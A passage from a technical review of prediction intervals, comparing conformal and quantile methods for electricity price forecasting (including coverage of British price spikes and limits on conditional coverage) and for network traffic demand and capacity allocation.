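| Kath and Ziel | Nord Pool, July to December 2013 | 90% | 89.5% to 90.3% | QRA 80.9% |
| Kath and Ziel | German intraday, June 2014 to September 2016 | 90% | 89.4% to 90.2% | QRA 83.3% |
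| Kath and Ziel | GEFCom, December 2012 to December 2013 | 90% | 85.4% to 87.7% | QRA 87.4% |
| Zaffran and colleagues | French day-ahead, 2019 | 90% | On target with ACI, above it with other versions | None |
| Dutot and colleagues | French day-ahead, January 2020 to August 2021 | Several levels | On target with matched errors | Two of five quantile models on target |
| Dutot and colleagues | French day-ahead, September to December 2021 | Several levels | Below target for single models | All five quantile models below target |
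| Brusaferri and colleagues | German day-ahead, June 2019 to December 2020 | 80% | 77% to 81% | Uncorrected networks 74% to 78% |
| Brusaferri and colleagues | Six Italian zones, August 2018 to August 2019 | 80% | 75% to 82% | Uncorrected networks 70% to 85% |

A method that covered 90% on Nord Pool is not necessarily better than one that covered 86% on GEFCom, because some markets were harder to forecast than others. The standard deviation of prices was €8.64 in the Nord Pool data, compared with €14.52 in the German intraday data and $15.26 on GEFCom. The same lasso method produced intervals almost three times as wide on GEFCom as on Nord Pool. The period also matters, since the French results changed within a single study when prices rose.

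Winkler scores are not comparable across nominal levels either. Each euro by which a price falls outside the interval adds 20 to the score at the 90% level but only 10 at the 80% level. The reported widths are also hard to compare, because Kath and Ziel give means while Zaffran and colleagues give medians.

The studies also used different amounts of calibration data, from about 82 days per hour in Kath and Ziel's test to a year and a half in Zaffran and colleagues' test. Some studies recommend a method that their own researchers designed and may have tuned more carefully than the alternatives. Comparing methods on the same market and days is much safer, but a forecaster still has to repeat the comparison on the series they plan to forecast.

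## When average coverage is right and price spikes are missed

Most price studies measure coverage over the whole test period or separately for each hour of the day. Agrawal and O'Sullivan, of University College London, also measured it in the hours with the highest prices. In November 2026 they reported that a neural network's 90% intervals for Britain's day-ahead auction contained 89.5% of all prices in 2025 but only 12% of those above £200 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Conformal calibration raised overall coverage to 90%, but coverage of prices above £200 rose only to 19%.

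### The British test

From 2023 to 2025, the yearly median price in this auction stayed within a band of about £18/MWh, while the yearly maximum rose from £260 to £430 and then £620. The price exceeded £200 in 30 hours of 2024 and 52 hours of 2025. But it exceeded £150 in fewer hours in 2025 (123) than in 2023 (537), when prices were generally higher.

The test covered all 8,759 hours of 2025, with the 09:20 cut-off and weekly refitting described earlier. It compared five models:

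- The historical benchmark takes quantiles of the past year's prices at the same hour of the day.
- Linear quantile regression uses 31 inputs, with a separate model for each hour and quantile.
- LEAR-QRA starts from LEAR, a lasso regression that price forecasters often use as a benchmark. QRA turns the point forecasts of three LEAR versions, trained on windows of different lengths, into quantiles.
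- The quantile regression forest grows 500 decision trees, finds the past hours that the trees group with the new one, and takes quantiles of the actual prices in those hours.
- The neural network, a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, reads the previous day's 24 prices. It combines them with forecasts of demand, wind and solar output and with recent gas and carbon prices to predict the whole next day.

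Agrawal and O'Sullivan then tried two ways of improving the network's intervals. The first, conformalised quantile regression, corrected the two bounds separately, using corrections that were either fixed for the whole year or recalculated every day. The second, QRA, combined the network's quantiles with the forest's and, in a second version, with LEAR-QRA's as well. The table shows the results for 90% intervals.

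| Method | Coverage, all hours | Mean width (£/MWh) | Winkler score | Coverage above £150 (123 hours) | Coverage above £200 (52 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical benchmark | 86.4% | 92.7 | 147.4 | 15% | 0% |
| Linear quantile regression | 82.3% | 36.8 | 67.6 | 44% | 8% |
| LEAR-QRA | 89.3% | 37.4 | 71.2 | 28% | 6% |
| Forest | 91.7% | 36.6 | 47.8 | 76% | 71% |
| Network | 89.5% | 32.5 | 51.2 | 51% | 12% |
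| Network, fixed correction | 91.2% | 34.3 | 51.3 | 51% | 12% |
| Network, rolling correction | 90.0% | 34.1 | 51.7 | 55% | 19% |
| QRA, network and forest | 89.3% | 32.8 | 44.1 | 79% | 65% |
| QRA, all three | 90.0% | 32.8 | 44.1 | 79% | 65% |

In the 52 hours above £200, the network's intervals contained the price 6 times and the forest's 37 times. Most of the usual measures did not show this difference. The network's CRPS was 4.4% better than the forest's, which could easily be due to chance, and both models' reliability diagrams lay close to the diagonal. Only the Winkler score was better for the forest. In the 149 hours with negative prices, the network did better, covering 87% of outcomes compared with the forest's 70%.

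### Room for 438 misses

A 90% interval with equal tails allows the price to exceed the upper bound in 5% of hours, or about 438 of 8,759. There were only 52 spikes, so a forecaster could miss all of them and still achieve 90% coverage. The price exceeded the upper bound of the network's uncorrected intervals in 4.7% of hours, or about 412, and at most 46 of those hours had prices above £200.

Average coverage is also too coarse to show the difference between the two models. Covering 37 spikes instead of 6 raises the year's coverage by 0.35 percentage points (31 of 8,759 hours), which is probably less than the margin of error for a year's coverage.

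These few hours can matter more to the user than hundreds of ordinary misses. Suppose a retailer buys 100 MWh in an hour when the upper bound is £150/MWh. A price of £155/MWh and a price of £400/MWh would each count as one miss, but the retailer would pay £500 more than the bound implied in the first case and £25,000 more in the second.

### One correction for every hour

The rolling correction pooled the network's errors from all hours of the last 60 days, about 1,440 errors. It moved every upper bound for the next day by the same amount, the 0.95 quantile of the differences between price and upper bound. A quiet Sunday night and a January evening with little spare capacity therefore got the same correction in pounds.

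About 70 of the 1,440 errors lie above the 0.95 quantile, and their size does not affect that correction. The correction is the same whether the price exceeded its bound by £20 or by £400 in those hours.

Over the year, the rolling correction widened the average interval by £1.60 and brought average coverage close to its target. Before correction, 5.8% of prices fell below the network's interval and 4.7% above it; afterwards, 4.8% fell below and 5.2% above. Coverage of the 80% intervals rose from 77.8% to 80.1%. But such a small shift can capture only the spikes that lie just outside the interval. The rolling correction covered 10 of the 52 spikes instead of 6, and the fixed correction covered no more than before. The Winkler score became slightly worse in both cases, because the extra width in ordinary hours added more to the score than the additional hits removed.

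QRA distributed interval width better across hours. Its regressions usually gave the forest more weight in both tails and the network more weight in the centre. From January 2 to 8, 2025, prices exceeded £150 in 13 hours. The network's intervals covered four of those hours and averaged £46 wide that week. The three-model combination covered 11 with an average width of £51, and the forest also covered 11 with £55. Over the whole year, the combination's intervals were only £0.30 wider than the network's. Adding LEAR-QRA improved the forecasts in the centre of the distribution but did not change coverage of the spikes.

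Agrawal and O'Sullivan attribute the difference between the two models to their design. The forest keeps past spikes as they were and can return them when conditions look similar. The network fits a smooth function to data in which prices above £200 are very rare, so its upper quantile stays closer to typical levels. This explanation is plausible, but the two models also had different inputs and training windows. The forest had data on outages, imports and the state of the balancing market that the network lacked. The linear regression had nearly all of these inputs but covered only 8% of the spikes, so the inputs alone cannot explain the forest's success.

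This forest, like the random forests in the French test, cannot predict a price higher than any in its training window, so its interval could not have contained the record price of £620 when it first occurred.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Even a perfect forecaster would do badly on hours picked afterwards because their prices were extreme, so the 12% figure is less damning than it looks. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with a simulation. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part, with a variance of 1/3, and unpredictable noise, with a variance of 2/3. The simulation compared three forecasters. The perfect one knew the predictable part, the second always issued the long-run distribution, and the "extremist" always added 2.5 to the perfect forecast.

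| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, all outcomes | Mean absolute error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

A forecaster who always predicts a disaster is useless in general but beats other forecasters when a disaster happens. Judging forecasters only after disasters therefore encourages them to predict one every day.

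In the same set-up, the perfect forecaster's 90% intervals would contain only about 48% of the highest 5% of outcomes, and about 14% of the highest 0.6%, which is the share of British hours above £200. The network's 12% coverage therefore does not by itself prove that its intervals were faulty.

Agrawal and O'Sullivan cite this problem. They fixed their price thresholds in advance, but the problem remains because they still selected the hours by their actual prices.

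The comparison with the forest is better evidence. Lerch and colleagues found that the dilemma fades when outcomes are highly predictable, and the forest covered 71% of the spikes with information available at 09:20. It didn't do so by routinely predicting extreme prices, since its intervals were only £4 wider on average than the network's. It also beat the network on scores that count every hour of the year, which a model that routinely predicted extremes could not do. At the 0.95 quantile, its average pinball loss was £1.22, compared with £1.39 for the network and £1.15 for the combinations.

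The *threshold-weighted CRPS*, a score designed for extremes, evaluates only the part of the predicted distribution above a chosen value, but includes every hour, even those without an extreme outcome. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster again scored best on it, with 0.018 against 0.575 for the extremist. One can also group the cases by forecast instead of outcome, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends. For the British data, one could take all hours in which the forest's upper bound exceeded £200 and check how often the network's intervals contained the price. A calibrated forecaster with the same information as the forest should reach about 90% in those hours.

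### How much 52 hours can prove

If the 52 hours were independent, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points for the forest's coverage and 4 for the network's. But the hours are not independent, because high prices came in episodes and were concentrated in January. If the spikes amount to ten independent episodes, the standard errors are roughly 14 and 10 points. The gap of nearly 60 points between the two models would still be hard to explain by chance. The forest and the combinations differ by three hours, which is far too little to rank them. Agrawal and O'Sullivan acknowledge that these estimates are imprecise but give no confidence intervals.

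The results also come from one market in one year. Habitat Energy, a battery company active in that market, provided access to data and commented on the study but had no part in its design or analysis.

The conclusion about conformal prediction is limited because Agrawal and O'Sullivan tested only corrections that pool all hours, and only on the network. They did not calibrate each hour of the day separately, as Brusaferri and colleagues did for Germany and Italy, or scale the correction to the expected difficulty of the hour. O'Connor and colleagues had already noted in their review that conformal methods need more work under extreme price swings, and the British study confirms this for the simplest version.

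### Why no method can guarantee every situation

Ideally, an interval would have 90% coverage in every situation a forecaster can recognise in advance. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proved that this is impossible without further assumptions about the data. If a method guarantees conditional coverage of at least 1 − α for every possible distribution and almost every situation x, then its intervals have infinite expected width at almost every x that has zero probability of recurring exactly.

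The idea of the proof is that nobody can learn about a situation that has never occurred. It can be told in four steps:

1. Take a range of conditions around x so narrow that the past data almost certainly contain no case from it, such as demand, wind and gas prices within a hair's breadth of tomorrow's forecasts.
2. Imagine two markets that are identical outside this range. Inside it, prices are ordinary in the first market, but in the second they are spread over millions of pounds.
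3. The past data look the same in both markets, so the method almost always produces the same interval in both.
4. To keep its promise in the second market, the method needs an interval millions of pounds wide, so it must publish that interval in the first market too. Because the spread in the second market could be any size, no finite width is enough.

The theorem does not apply to conditions that recur exactly, such as the hour of the day, so a forecaster can calibrate intervals for 18:00 on past errors at 18:00. A good model can also come close to 90% coverage under all conditions in a real market, because similar conditions usually produce similar prices. The theorem rules out only a guarantee of coverage under all conditions that does not rely on this similarity.

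A natural compromise is to require coverage in every group that contains at least a share δ of all cases. Intervals that miss at most a share α × δ of all cases meet this requirement, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, its miss rate would be at most α. For 90% intervals and groups of at least 1% of hours, this means 99.9% coverage overall, and a conformal interval needs at least 999 calibration errors to have a finite width at that level. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) proved in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that no method with this guarantee can do essentially better than making all the intervals this wide. The requirement covers too many groups, including arbitrary collections of hours that have nothing in common, so the forecaster has to name the groups that matter.

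### Calibrating by group

The coverage guarantee is easy to obtain for each group if the forecaster names a few groups in advance. *Mondrian conformal prediction* runs the ordinary procedure separately in each group, using that group's own calibration errors. *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023) explains that the guarantee then holds in every group, provided that the data are exchangeable within it. Lei and Wasserman point out that the impossibility theorem does not apply here because each group has a positive probability, so the forecaster has seen cases from it before.

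The groups should depend only on what the forecaster knows when issuing the interval. For British prices, an obvious choice is the forecast *residual load*, which is demand minus wind and solar output. In 2023 and 2024, 40% of hours with a forecast residual load of at least 30 gigawatts had prices above £150, compared with 3.5% of all hours. Agrawal and O'Sullivan did not report coverage for this group in 2025, although doing so would have avoided the forecaster's dilemma.

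A forecaster can even guarantee coverage for groups defined by the outcome. In Vovk's version of the method, the forecaster could decide whether to include a price of £250 in tomorrow's interval by comparing the error that price would imply only with errors from past hours above £200. If the data were exchangeable, the intervals would then contain at least 90% of prices above £200. But errors in those hours are large, so the intervals would also include £250 on many quiet days.

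### What a small group costs

In an invented example, 2% of hours are tight: forecast supply barely exceeds forecast demand. Price forecast errors are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of £10 in ordinary hours and £60 in tight ones. The forecaster wants an upper bound that the price exceeds 5% of the time, and calibrates it on 60 days of errors. The table gives the margin each method would add to the point forecast if the error distributions were known exactly.

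| | Ordinary hours | Tight hours | All hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration errors in 60 days | 1,411 | 29 | 1,440 |
| Pooled: margin | £17.2 | £17.2 | £17.2 |
| Pooled: miss rate | 4.3% | 39% | 5% |
| By group: margin | £16.4 | £98.7 | £18.1 (average) |
| By group: miss rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Grouping reduces the miss rate in tight hours from 39% to 5%, and the average margin grows by only 90 pence. However, each group needs enough calibration data of its own. With only 29 errors from tight hours, k = ⌈30 × 0.95⌉ = 29, so the largest error would set the margin for those hours. That margin would average about £122 instead of £99, and its coverage would vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points in ordinary hours.

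A longer record makes the bound more reliable, but only slowly. By Marques's figures, given earlier, a 95% bound needs 1,270 errors to come within 1 point of its target with 90% probability. If 2% of hours are tight, collecting that many errors takes more than seven years. In real markets, tight hours also cluster, so 29 of them might come from only seven or eight evenings. In summer, a 60-day window might contain fewer than 19 tight hours, and the conformal bound would then be infinite. The forecaster would have to define the group more broadly or keep tight hours from previous winters in the calibration set, although the market may have changed since then.

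Groups also overlap. A windless January evening belongs to winter, to the evening peak and to the tight hours, and a separate calibration for every combination would leave very few errors in each. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, instead make the correction a sum of terms, one for each group to which the hour belongs, and fit the terms by quantile regression. Without randomisation, coverage in each group is at least 1 − α and at most

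1 − α + m / ((n + 1) × p),

where m is the number of groups, n the number of calibration errors and p the group's share of cases. With five groups and a year of hourly errors, a group with 2% of hours could exceed its target by up to 2.9 points. With 60 days of errors, the formula allows 17 points, which for a 90% interval is no limit at all.

Their method solves a new regression for every forecast. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) needs only one regression for all forecasts and also allows partial group membership, so an hour could count as half tight. For a single fixed calibration set, *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds how far a group's coverage can fall below target, but this bound also loosens in proportion to the group's rarity. These guarantees assume exchangeable or independent data, so a forecaster in a changing market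 still has to check coverage by group in a rolling-origin test.

### Local corrections and better models

Hard boundaries between groups are somewhat arbitrary, since an hour just below the threshold for tightness resembles one just above it. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues, 2025) avoids them, as some methods described earlier do, by giving more weight to calibration errors from conditions similar to those of the new forecast. In one version, the weight is exp(−γ × d²), where d is the distance between the two sets of conditions and γ determines how quickly the weight falls as d increases. On day-ahead solar forecasts from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, the method raised coverage of 90% intervals for the Texas grid as a whole from 77.5% to 90.1%, with no increase in width. For individual solar sites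 in Texas, coverage rose from 47.9% to 90.1%.

Those figures are averages and compare the method only with uncorrected forecasts, so they are not evidence that it covers rare, difficult hours. Weighting also adds no data, so if only a few past hours resemble tomorrow evening, the correction depends on those few, just as it does with a small group.

Normalised scores need less data because one calibration set serves all hours. Scores based on the model's own predicted distribution, as in *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction*, would probably have helped the British network little, because that distribution failed before spikes. The forest's distribution, or the disagreement between the two models, might have worked better.

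Improving the underlying forecast is the only remedy the British study showed to work. A weaker model can still be useful in a combined forecast if it errs in different hours from the stronger one, as the forest did. A forecaster could then calibrate the combined forecast separately for tight and ordinary hours, which Agrawal and O'Sullivan did not try.

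## Tests on network traffic demand

Network operators need prediction intervals for much the same reasons as grid operators, but researchers have tested far fewer intervals on network traffic than on electricity prices. Studies that measure a benefit to operations often leave out coverage. Network records also omit demand that the network could not carry, a gap that price records don't have.

### What operators forecast

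An operator may forecast the load on one link, the demand between two points, or the traffic in a mobile cell (the area that a base station's antenna serves). Link load is the easiest to measure because routers count the data they send and operators can read the counts every few minutes.

A link's load can change even when users' demand does not. Suppose link A carries 4 Gbit/s and link B carries 5 Gbit/s. If A fails and all its traffic moves to B, the load on B rises to 9 Gbit/s, probably far outside any interval based on its past load. A forecaster who predicts the demand between each pair of points can recalculate every link's load for the new routes. Operators arrange these demands in a *demand matrix*, with a row for each origin and a column for each destination.

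Demand matrices are hard to measure. *DeeP-TE* (2025), which proposes a way to choose routes without knowing the matrix, notes that link rates alone do not determine it. A network of 12 nodes has 132 origin-destination pairs, but 30 links give only 30 equations. Operators can count traffic flows at the routers instead, but the counts arrive at different times, and busy routers may drop some updates. *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering* (2025) reports the effect in a large commercial cloud network, where different controllers' figures for the same time window differed by more than 10% for a quarter of all pairs. For those pairs, measured coverage depends partly on which controller's figures the forecaster treats as the truth.

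Demand between two points also has *bursts*, short periods of much heavier traffic. *TUBO* (Yuan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) counted a reading as a burst if it was more than 2.576 standard deviations above the mean of its time window. The table gives the paper's figures for three research networks.

| Network | Nodes / links | Median demand (Mbit/s) | Highest demand (Mbit/s) | Share of bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
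| Abilene (United States) | 12 / 30 | 9.19 | 119,319 | 2.21% |
| GEANT (Europe) | 23 / 74 | 0.527 | 19,088 | 1.29% |
| CERNET (China) | 14 / 32 | 9.14 | 9,858 | 0.84% |

If demand were normally distributed, about 0.5% of readings would count as bursts. The actual shares were roughly two to four times that, so bounds that assume normal errors will probably miss too often at high coverage levels.

Some of the extreme values may be false. Abilene's links carried at most about 10 Gbit/s, so two of its nodes could hardly have exchanged 119 Gbit/s. One such value can make a margin based on the standard deviation far too wide, but it barely affects a conformal bound, which depends on the rank of the errors and not on the size of the largest ones.

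### What capacity errors cost

Alcalá-Marín, Bega and colleagues (2025), in *AZTEC+*, set out four costs of allocating capacity. They consider a mobile network that the operator divides into *slices*, each reserved for one customer or service under its own agreement. The costs are:

- unused capacity, at a fixed price per megabit per second
- unserved demand, for which the operator compensates the customer each time capacity falls short
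- starting up new capacity, which delays the traffic that will use it
- reconfiguring existing capacity, which also delays traffic

The first two resemble the costs in the cost-ratio rule, except that the compensation is a fixed sum. The operator pays the same whether capacity falls short by 1 Mbit/s or by 500. Let κ_o be the price of one unused unit, κ_s the compensation, F(x) the probability that demand is at most x, and f(x) the probability density of demand at x. One more unit of capacity costs κ_o × F(x) on average and saves κ_s × f(x), so the best capacity satisfies

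κ_o × F(x) = κ_s × f(x).

The best quantile therefore depends on how variable demand is, as well as on the two costs. Suppose an unused Mbit/s costs $1, a breach costs $1,000, and demand is normally distributed. If the standard deviation is 50 Mbit/s, the operator should cover 98% of outcomes. If it is 200 Mbit/s, covering 90% is cheapest, because each extra Mbit/s prevents fewer breaches. Customers may well object, since they would get the worst service when demand is hardest to predict. If they insisted on enough capacity for a minimum share of the time, the operator would need the corresponding quantile.

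The last two costs arise even when every forecast is right. On large public cloud services, a new virtual machine (a server simulated in software) takes more than 50 seconds to start, and sometimes up to 120. Alcalá-Marín and colleagues therefore give each slice some dedicated capacity that stays fixed for a long interval, and let all slices draw on a shared reserve that the operator reallocates more often. In their illustrative example, this cut the total cost by 47% but left slightly more capacity unused.

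These costs affect the choice of interval. With adaptive conformal inference, the upper bound can move after every outcome, and an operator who follows it exactly may have to reconfigure the network each time. Capacity that stays fixed for several hours needs an upper bound on the highest demand over that period, like the day-long bands described earlier.

### The first conformal tests

An operator that allocates capacity automatically has to predict traffic for the next control interval, as Dashevskiy and Luo explain in their 2014 book chapter *Network Traffic Classification and Demand Prediction*. They appear to have run the first tests of conformal prediction on network demand. In 2008 they extended the method to time series and tried it on several public records of network traffic. In 2011 they combined it with *prediction with expert advice*, which merges the forecasts of several models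 according to each model's past performance, and tested the combination on artificial data and public traffic records.

Conformal prediction works on separate examples, each pairing some inputs with an outcome, so a forecaster must first cut the time series into such pairs. *Applying Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbors to time series data* (Tajmouati, El Wahbi and Dakkoun, 2021) shows one way to do this. A forecaster who predicts three readings at a time from the previous twelve might use readings 1 to 12 to predict readings 13 to 15 in the first example, then readings 4 to 15 to predict readings 16 to 18 in the next. The outcomes do not overlap, but the inputs do, and neighbouring examples remain related, so cutting up the series does not make the examples exchangeable.

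According to Tajmouati and colleagues, the 2011 study and the 2014 book containing the chapter both concluded that the intervals were reliable in practice, even though the data were not exchangeable. This is plausible, because Barber and Pananjady later proved that dependence reduces coverage only slightly if it lasts a short time compared with the calibration record. But, as with price spikes, intervals could miss every burst and still look reliable on average, because bursts make up only 1% or 2% of readings. Tajmouati and colleagues' own tests used simulated series and British milk production, so they provide no further evidence about networks.

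### Hourly traffic in mobile cells

In *MetaSTNet*, Ma and Yang (2025) built prediction intervals for mobile traffic in places with little past data. They trained a neural network using simulated traffic, then adjusted it with a few weeks of real traffic. The inputs also included news, social media posts and maps. They tested the intervals on hourly traffic from the city of Milan and the province of Trento, using seven days for testing and the previous 23 for training and calibration.

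Splitting 23 days in half would leave only 276 hourly errors per location for calibration. Ma and Yang instead used a version of *cross-conformal prediction*, which takes errors from several parts of the record:

1. Divide the 23 days into K blocks in chronological order.
2. Adjust the model on one block and record its errors on the next.
3. Move forward one block and repeat until the last block.
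4. Pool all the errors and use them to set the interval width, as in split conformal prediction.

With K = 2, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. With K = 5, four of the five blocks supply calibration errors, about 440 per location.

Five blocks gave the best results. In one-hour-ahead forecasts for Trento, using five blocks instead of two clearly raised coverage and made the intervals slightly narrower. In Milan it also raised coverage, but the intervals became wider, so part of the gain there may reflect the extra width. Using 10 or 15 blocks in Milan worked less well than using five. With 15 blocks, each block holds only about 37 hours of traffic for adjusting a model.

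Ma and Yang present coverage only in charts, without exact figures. They also state the usual conformal guarantee, but it does not apply here because hourly traffic is not exchangeable and the errors come from several versions of the model, each adjusted on different days. The test is also short. Even if the 168 hours at a single location were independent, which they are not, a 90% coverage figure would have a standard error of 2.3 percentage points.

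*EMForecaster* forecasts people's exposure to radio fields, not network traffic, up to 50 hours ahead, so its results are only indirect evidence about demand. On a measure that combines coverage and width, its intervals scored 49% better than those of a Transformer, a widely used type of neural network, but about the same as those of DLinear, a simple linear model.

The study also treats *stationarity*, meaning that a series' statistical properties stay the same over time, as a sign that periods are close to independent and therefore exchangeable. That inference is unsafe because a stationary series can still be strongly correlated, like the simulated errors of Zaffran and colleagues described earlier.

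### Reserving radio slots for urgent messages

Cohen, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Guaranteed Dynamic Scheduling of Ultra-Reliable Low-Latency Traffic via Conformal Prediction*, used conformal methods to allocate capacity directly. A base station shares its radio time between ordinary broadband and urgent messages, such as commands to machines. In their simulation, time consists of frames of 12 slots, and an urgent packet must go out in the slot in which it arises or the next one. Before each frame, the scheduler reserves some slots for urgent packets without knowing when they will arise. It works as follows:

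1. A forecasting model assigns a probability to every possible pattern of urgent packets in the frame.
2. The scheduler selects the most probable patterns until their probabilities add up to at least 1 − α_f, where α_f is the failure rate it allows for frame f.
3. It reserves enough slots to send every packet on time under each selected pattern, and leaves the other slots to broadband.
4. After the frame, it reduces α_f if any urgent packet failed to get a slot in time and otherwise raises it slightly.

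The fourth step is a form of adaptive conformal inference in which a failed frame counts as a miss. The scheduler updates a variable θ by

θ_{f+1} = θ_f + γ × (α − fail_f),

where α is the target failure rate, γ is the step size, and fail_f is 1 after a failed frame and 0 otherwise. It then sets α_f = ½ × (1 + sin(π × (θ_f − ½))), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as θ does. The long-run failure rate approaches its target whatever the traffic does and however bad the forecasting model is. A better model leaves more slots for broadband.

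In the simulation, the number of urgent packets had a 16% chance of rising by one from each frame to the next, and a 16% chance of falling by one. One forecasting model put each of these probabilities at 2%. A scheduler that relied on this model served 82% of frames on time, against a target of 90%. Another model put each probability at 40%, and the scheduler using it served 98% of frames on time but left only 45% of slots for broadband. With the conformal update, the scheduler met the 90% target with either model, and with the second it left 66% of slots for broadband.

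Cohen and colleagues also tested a 99% target over 4,000 frames, with γ = 0.05 and many mismatches between the model and the traffic. The conformal scheduler met the target each time. Over this many frames, the update rule guarantees at most 42 failures, close to the 40 that the target permits, provided that the scheduler covers whatever arrives when α_f is zero.

Failures can still occur in clusters. After 1,000 frames without a failure, θ has risen by 0.5, and up to 12 failures in a row could follow before α_f returns to zero. A long quiet period therefore leaves the urgent service less protected, which may be unacceptable if the messages control machinery. The evidence also comes only from simulated traffic with a simple pattern, whereas real urgent messages may arrive in large groups, for example when one fault sets off many alarms.

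### Margins without a conformal step

Forecasts with uncertainty estimates are especially useful for automatic network control, according to a survey by Mehrnia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks*. An operator can keep a larger safety margin when confidence is low and a smaller one when it is high. The survey also lists such forecasts as an open research direction. Two recent studies estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a neural network's forecast with random parts of the network switched off, and then measured how using these estimates affected operations.

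Yuan and colleagues use the uncertainty to choose between models. Their system, TUBO, first predicts whether a burst is coming. If it predicts one, the operator relies on current measurements or allocates extra capacity. Otherwise, TUBO uses the forecast from the neural network, out of four, with the lowest estimated uncertainty. Across the three research networks, TUBO reduced the average error about fourfold, in one comparison from 5.6 to 1.4 Mbit/s. Part of the gain came from excluding bursts from the values to be forecast.

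The burst warnings are less accurate than they first appear. The last column of the table follows from the other three.

| Network | Share of bursts | Correct forecasts | Bursts predicted | Warnings followed by a burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 3.37% | 93.9% | 92.5% | 35% |
| GEANT | 2.92% | 93.0% | 94.4% | 29% |
| CERNET | 1.57% | 88.9% | 86.3% | 11% |

TUBO catches most bursts, but it gives about two false warnings for every correct one on Abilene and about eight on CERNET. On Abilene, it is right less often than a forecaster that never predicts a burst, which would be right 96.6% of the time but useless, because it would miss every burst. Whether catching the bursts is worth the false warnings depends on how much harm a false warning does.

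Yuan and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose routes, and measured the *throughput penalty*, the shortfall from what the network could have carried if the operator had known demand in advance. On Abilene, the median penalty was 1.7% with TUBO, compared with 16% with a method that reacts to current traffic and 5.22% with the best earlier forecasting method. They report these results as ninefold and threefold improvements in throughput, but those ratios describe the penalty. Throughput with TUBO was 98.3% of the ideal, which is 17% higher than with the reactive method (84%) and 4% higher than with the earlier forecasts (about 95%). That is a useful gain, although the reactive method had only one path for each pair of nodes. With a second objective that favoured short delays, the penalty was 4.01% with TUBO, 16.64% with the reactive method and 6.57% with the earlier forecasts.

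None of these results measures coverage. Yuan and colleagues adjusted the uncertainty estimates to track the actual errors more closely, which raised the correlation from 0.29–0.43 to 0.50–0.62. Their descriptions conflict on whether the adjustment used training, validation or test data. Correlations of this size can help pick a model, but they do not show how often demand will exceed a bound. A forecaster could use the estimates as the predicted error size in a normalised conformal score and then check coverage on new data.

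In the 2026 conference paper *Addressing Uncertainty in Multi-Step Traffic-Driven Service Provisioning*, Maryam, Savva and colleagues turned dropout forecasts into upper bounds. They used Abilene data to predict the highest five-minute load in each half-hour, up to two or three hours ahead. They trained a separate network for each of the 12 nodes on about 13 days of data and tested it on the next four days. For each forecast, they ran the network 100 times and took the 0.90 or 0.95 quantile of the results as the upper bound. The alternative was a fixed margin equal to the mean forecast error plus three standard deviations.

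They then simulated an optical network that reserved capacity equal to the highest upper bound in each planning period. They multiplied all traffic by 30 to suit the network's capacity. The table gives the average unused and missing capacity, and the number of connections the operator had to move.

| Planning period | Margin | Unused (Gbit/s) | Missing (Gbit/s) | Connections moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
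| 2 hours | Fixed | 199.3 | 0.16 | 8 |
| 2 hours | Dropout, 0.90 | 41.5 | 3.74 | 10 |
| 2 hours | Dropout, 0.95 | 43.3 | 3.58 | 11 |
| 3 hours | Fixed | 225.0 | 0.13 | 7 |
| 3 hours | Dropout, 0.90 | 50.5 | 3.21 | 9 |
| 3 hours | Dropout, 0.95 | 54.2 | 3.11 | 8 |

Over two hours, the dropout margin with the 0.90 bound reduced unused capacity by 157.7 Gbit/s compared with the fixed margin, but increased missing capacity 23-fold, by 3.58 Gbit/s. Maryam and colleagues consider that increase very small compared with the savings. However, the dropout margin is cheaper only if a missing gigabit per second costs less than 44 times as much as an unused one. By the cost-ratio rule, an operator who needs the 0.99 quantile has a ratio of 99, so the fixed margin would be cheaper.

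The two bounds being compared also differ in strength. If errors are normal, three standard deviations above the mean is roughly the 0.999 quantile, and lowering the bound to the 0.90 quantile shrinks the margin by 57% without any better estimate of uncertainty. The average reduction in the test was 82% for the two-hour period.

One node accounts for much of the rest. Its fixed margins were 30 to 46 Gbit/s before scaling, more than two thirds of the total for all 12 nodes. Its dropout margins at the 0.90 level were about 1 Gbit/s. A few very large and possibly faulty readings probably inflated its standard deviation. The fixed margins also used errors from the test period, which an operator would not have in advance.

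Maryam and colleagues do not report how often demand exceeded the 0.90 and 0.95 bounds. I suspect it exceeded them more than 10% and 5% of the time, because the spread of dropout forecasts mainly reflects uncertainty about the model, while actual traffic varies around even a perfect forecast. A plain conformal upper bound at the same nominal level, calibrated on separate days, would have been a fairer baseline than the fixed margin.

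### Demand that a full link hides

Tests on real networks compare forecasts with recorded traffic, which can differ from what users wanted. When a link is full, it drops the excess, and the meter records only what got through. *The Public Option* (2011), a paper on the economics of internet access, describes how congestion lowers traffic by slowing each user's connection and by making some users give up. Suppose 1,000 people each want to watch a film that needs 5 Mbit/s, a total of 5 Gbit/s. If 100 of them give up and congestion leaves the other 900 with 4 Mbit/s each, the operator records only 3.6 Gbit/s.

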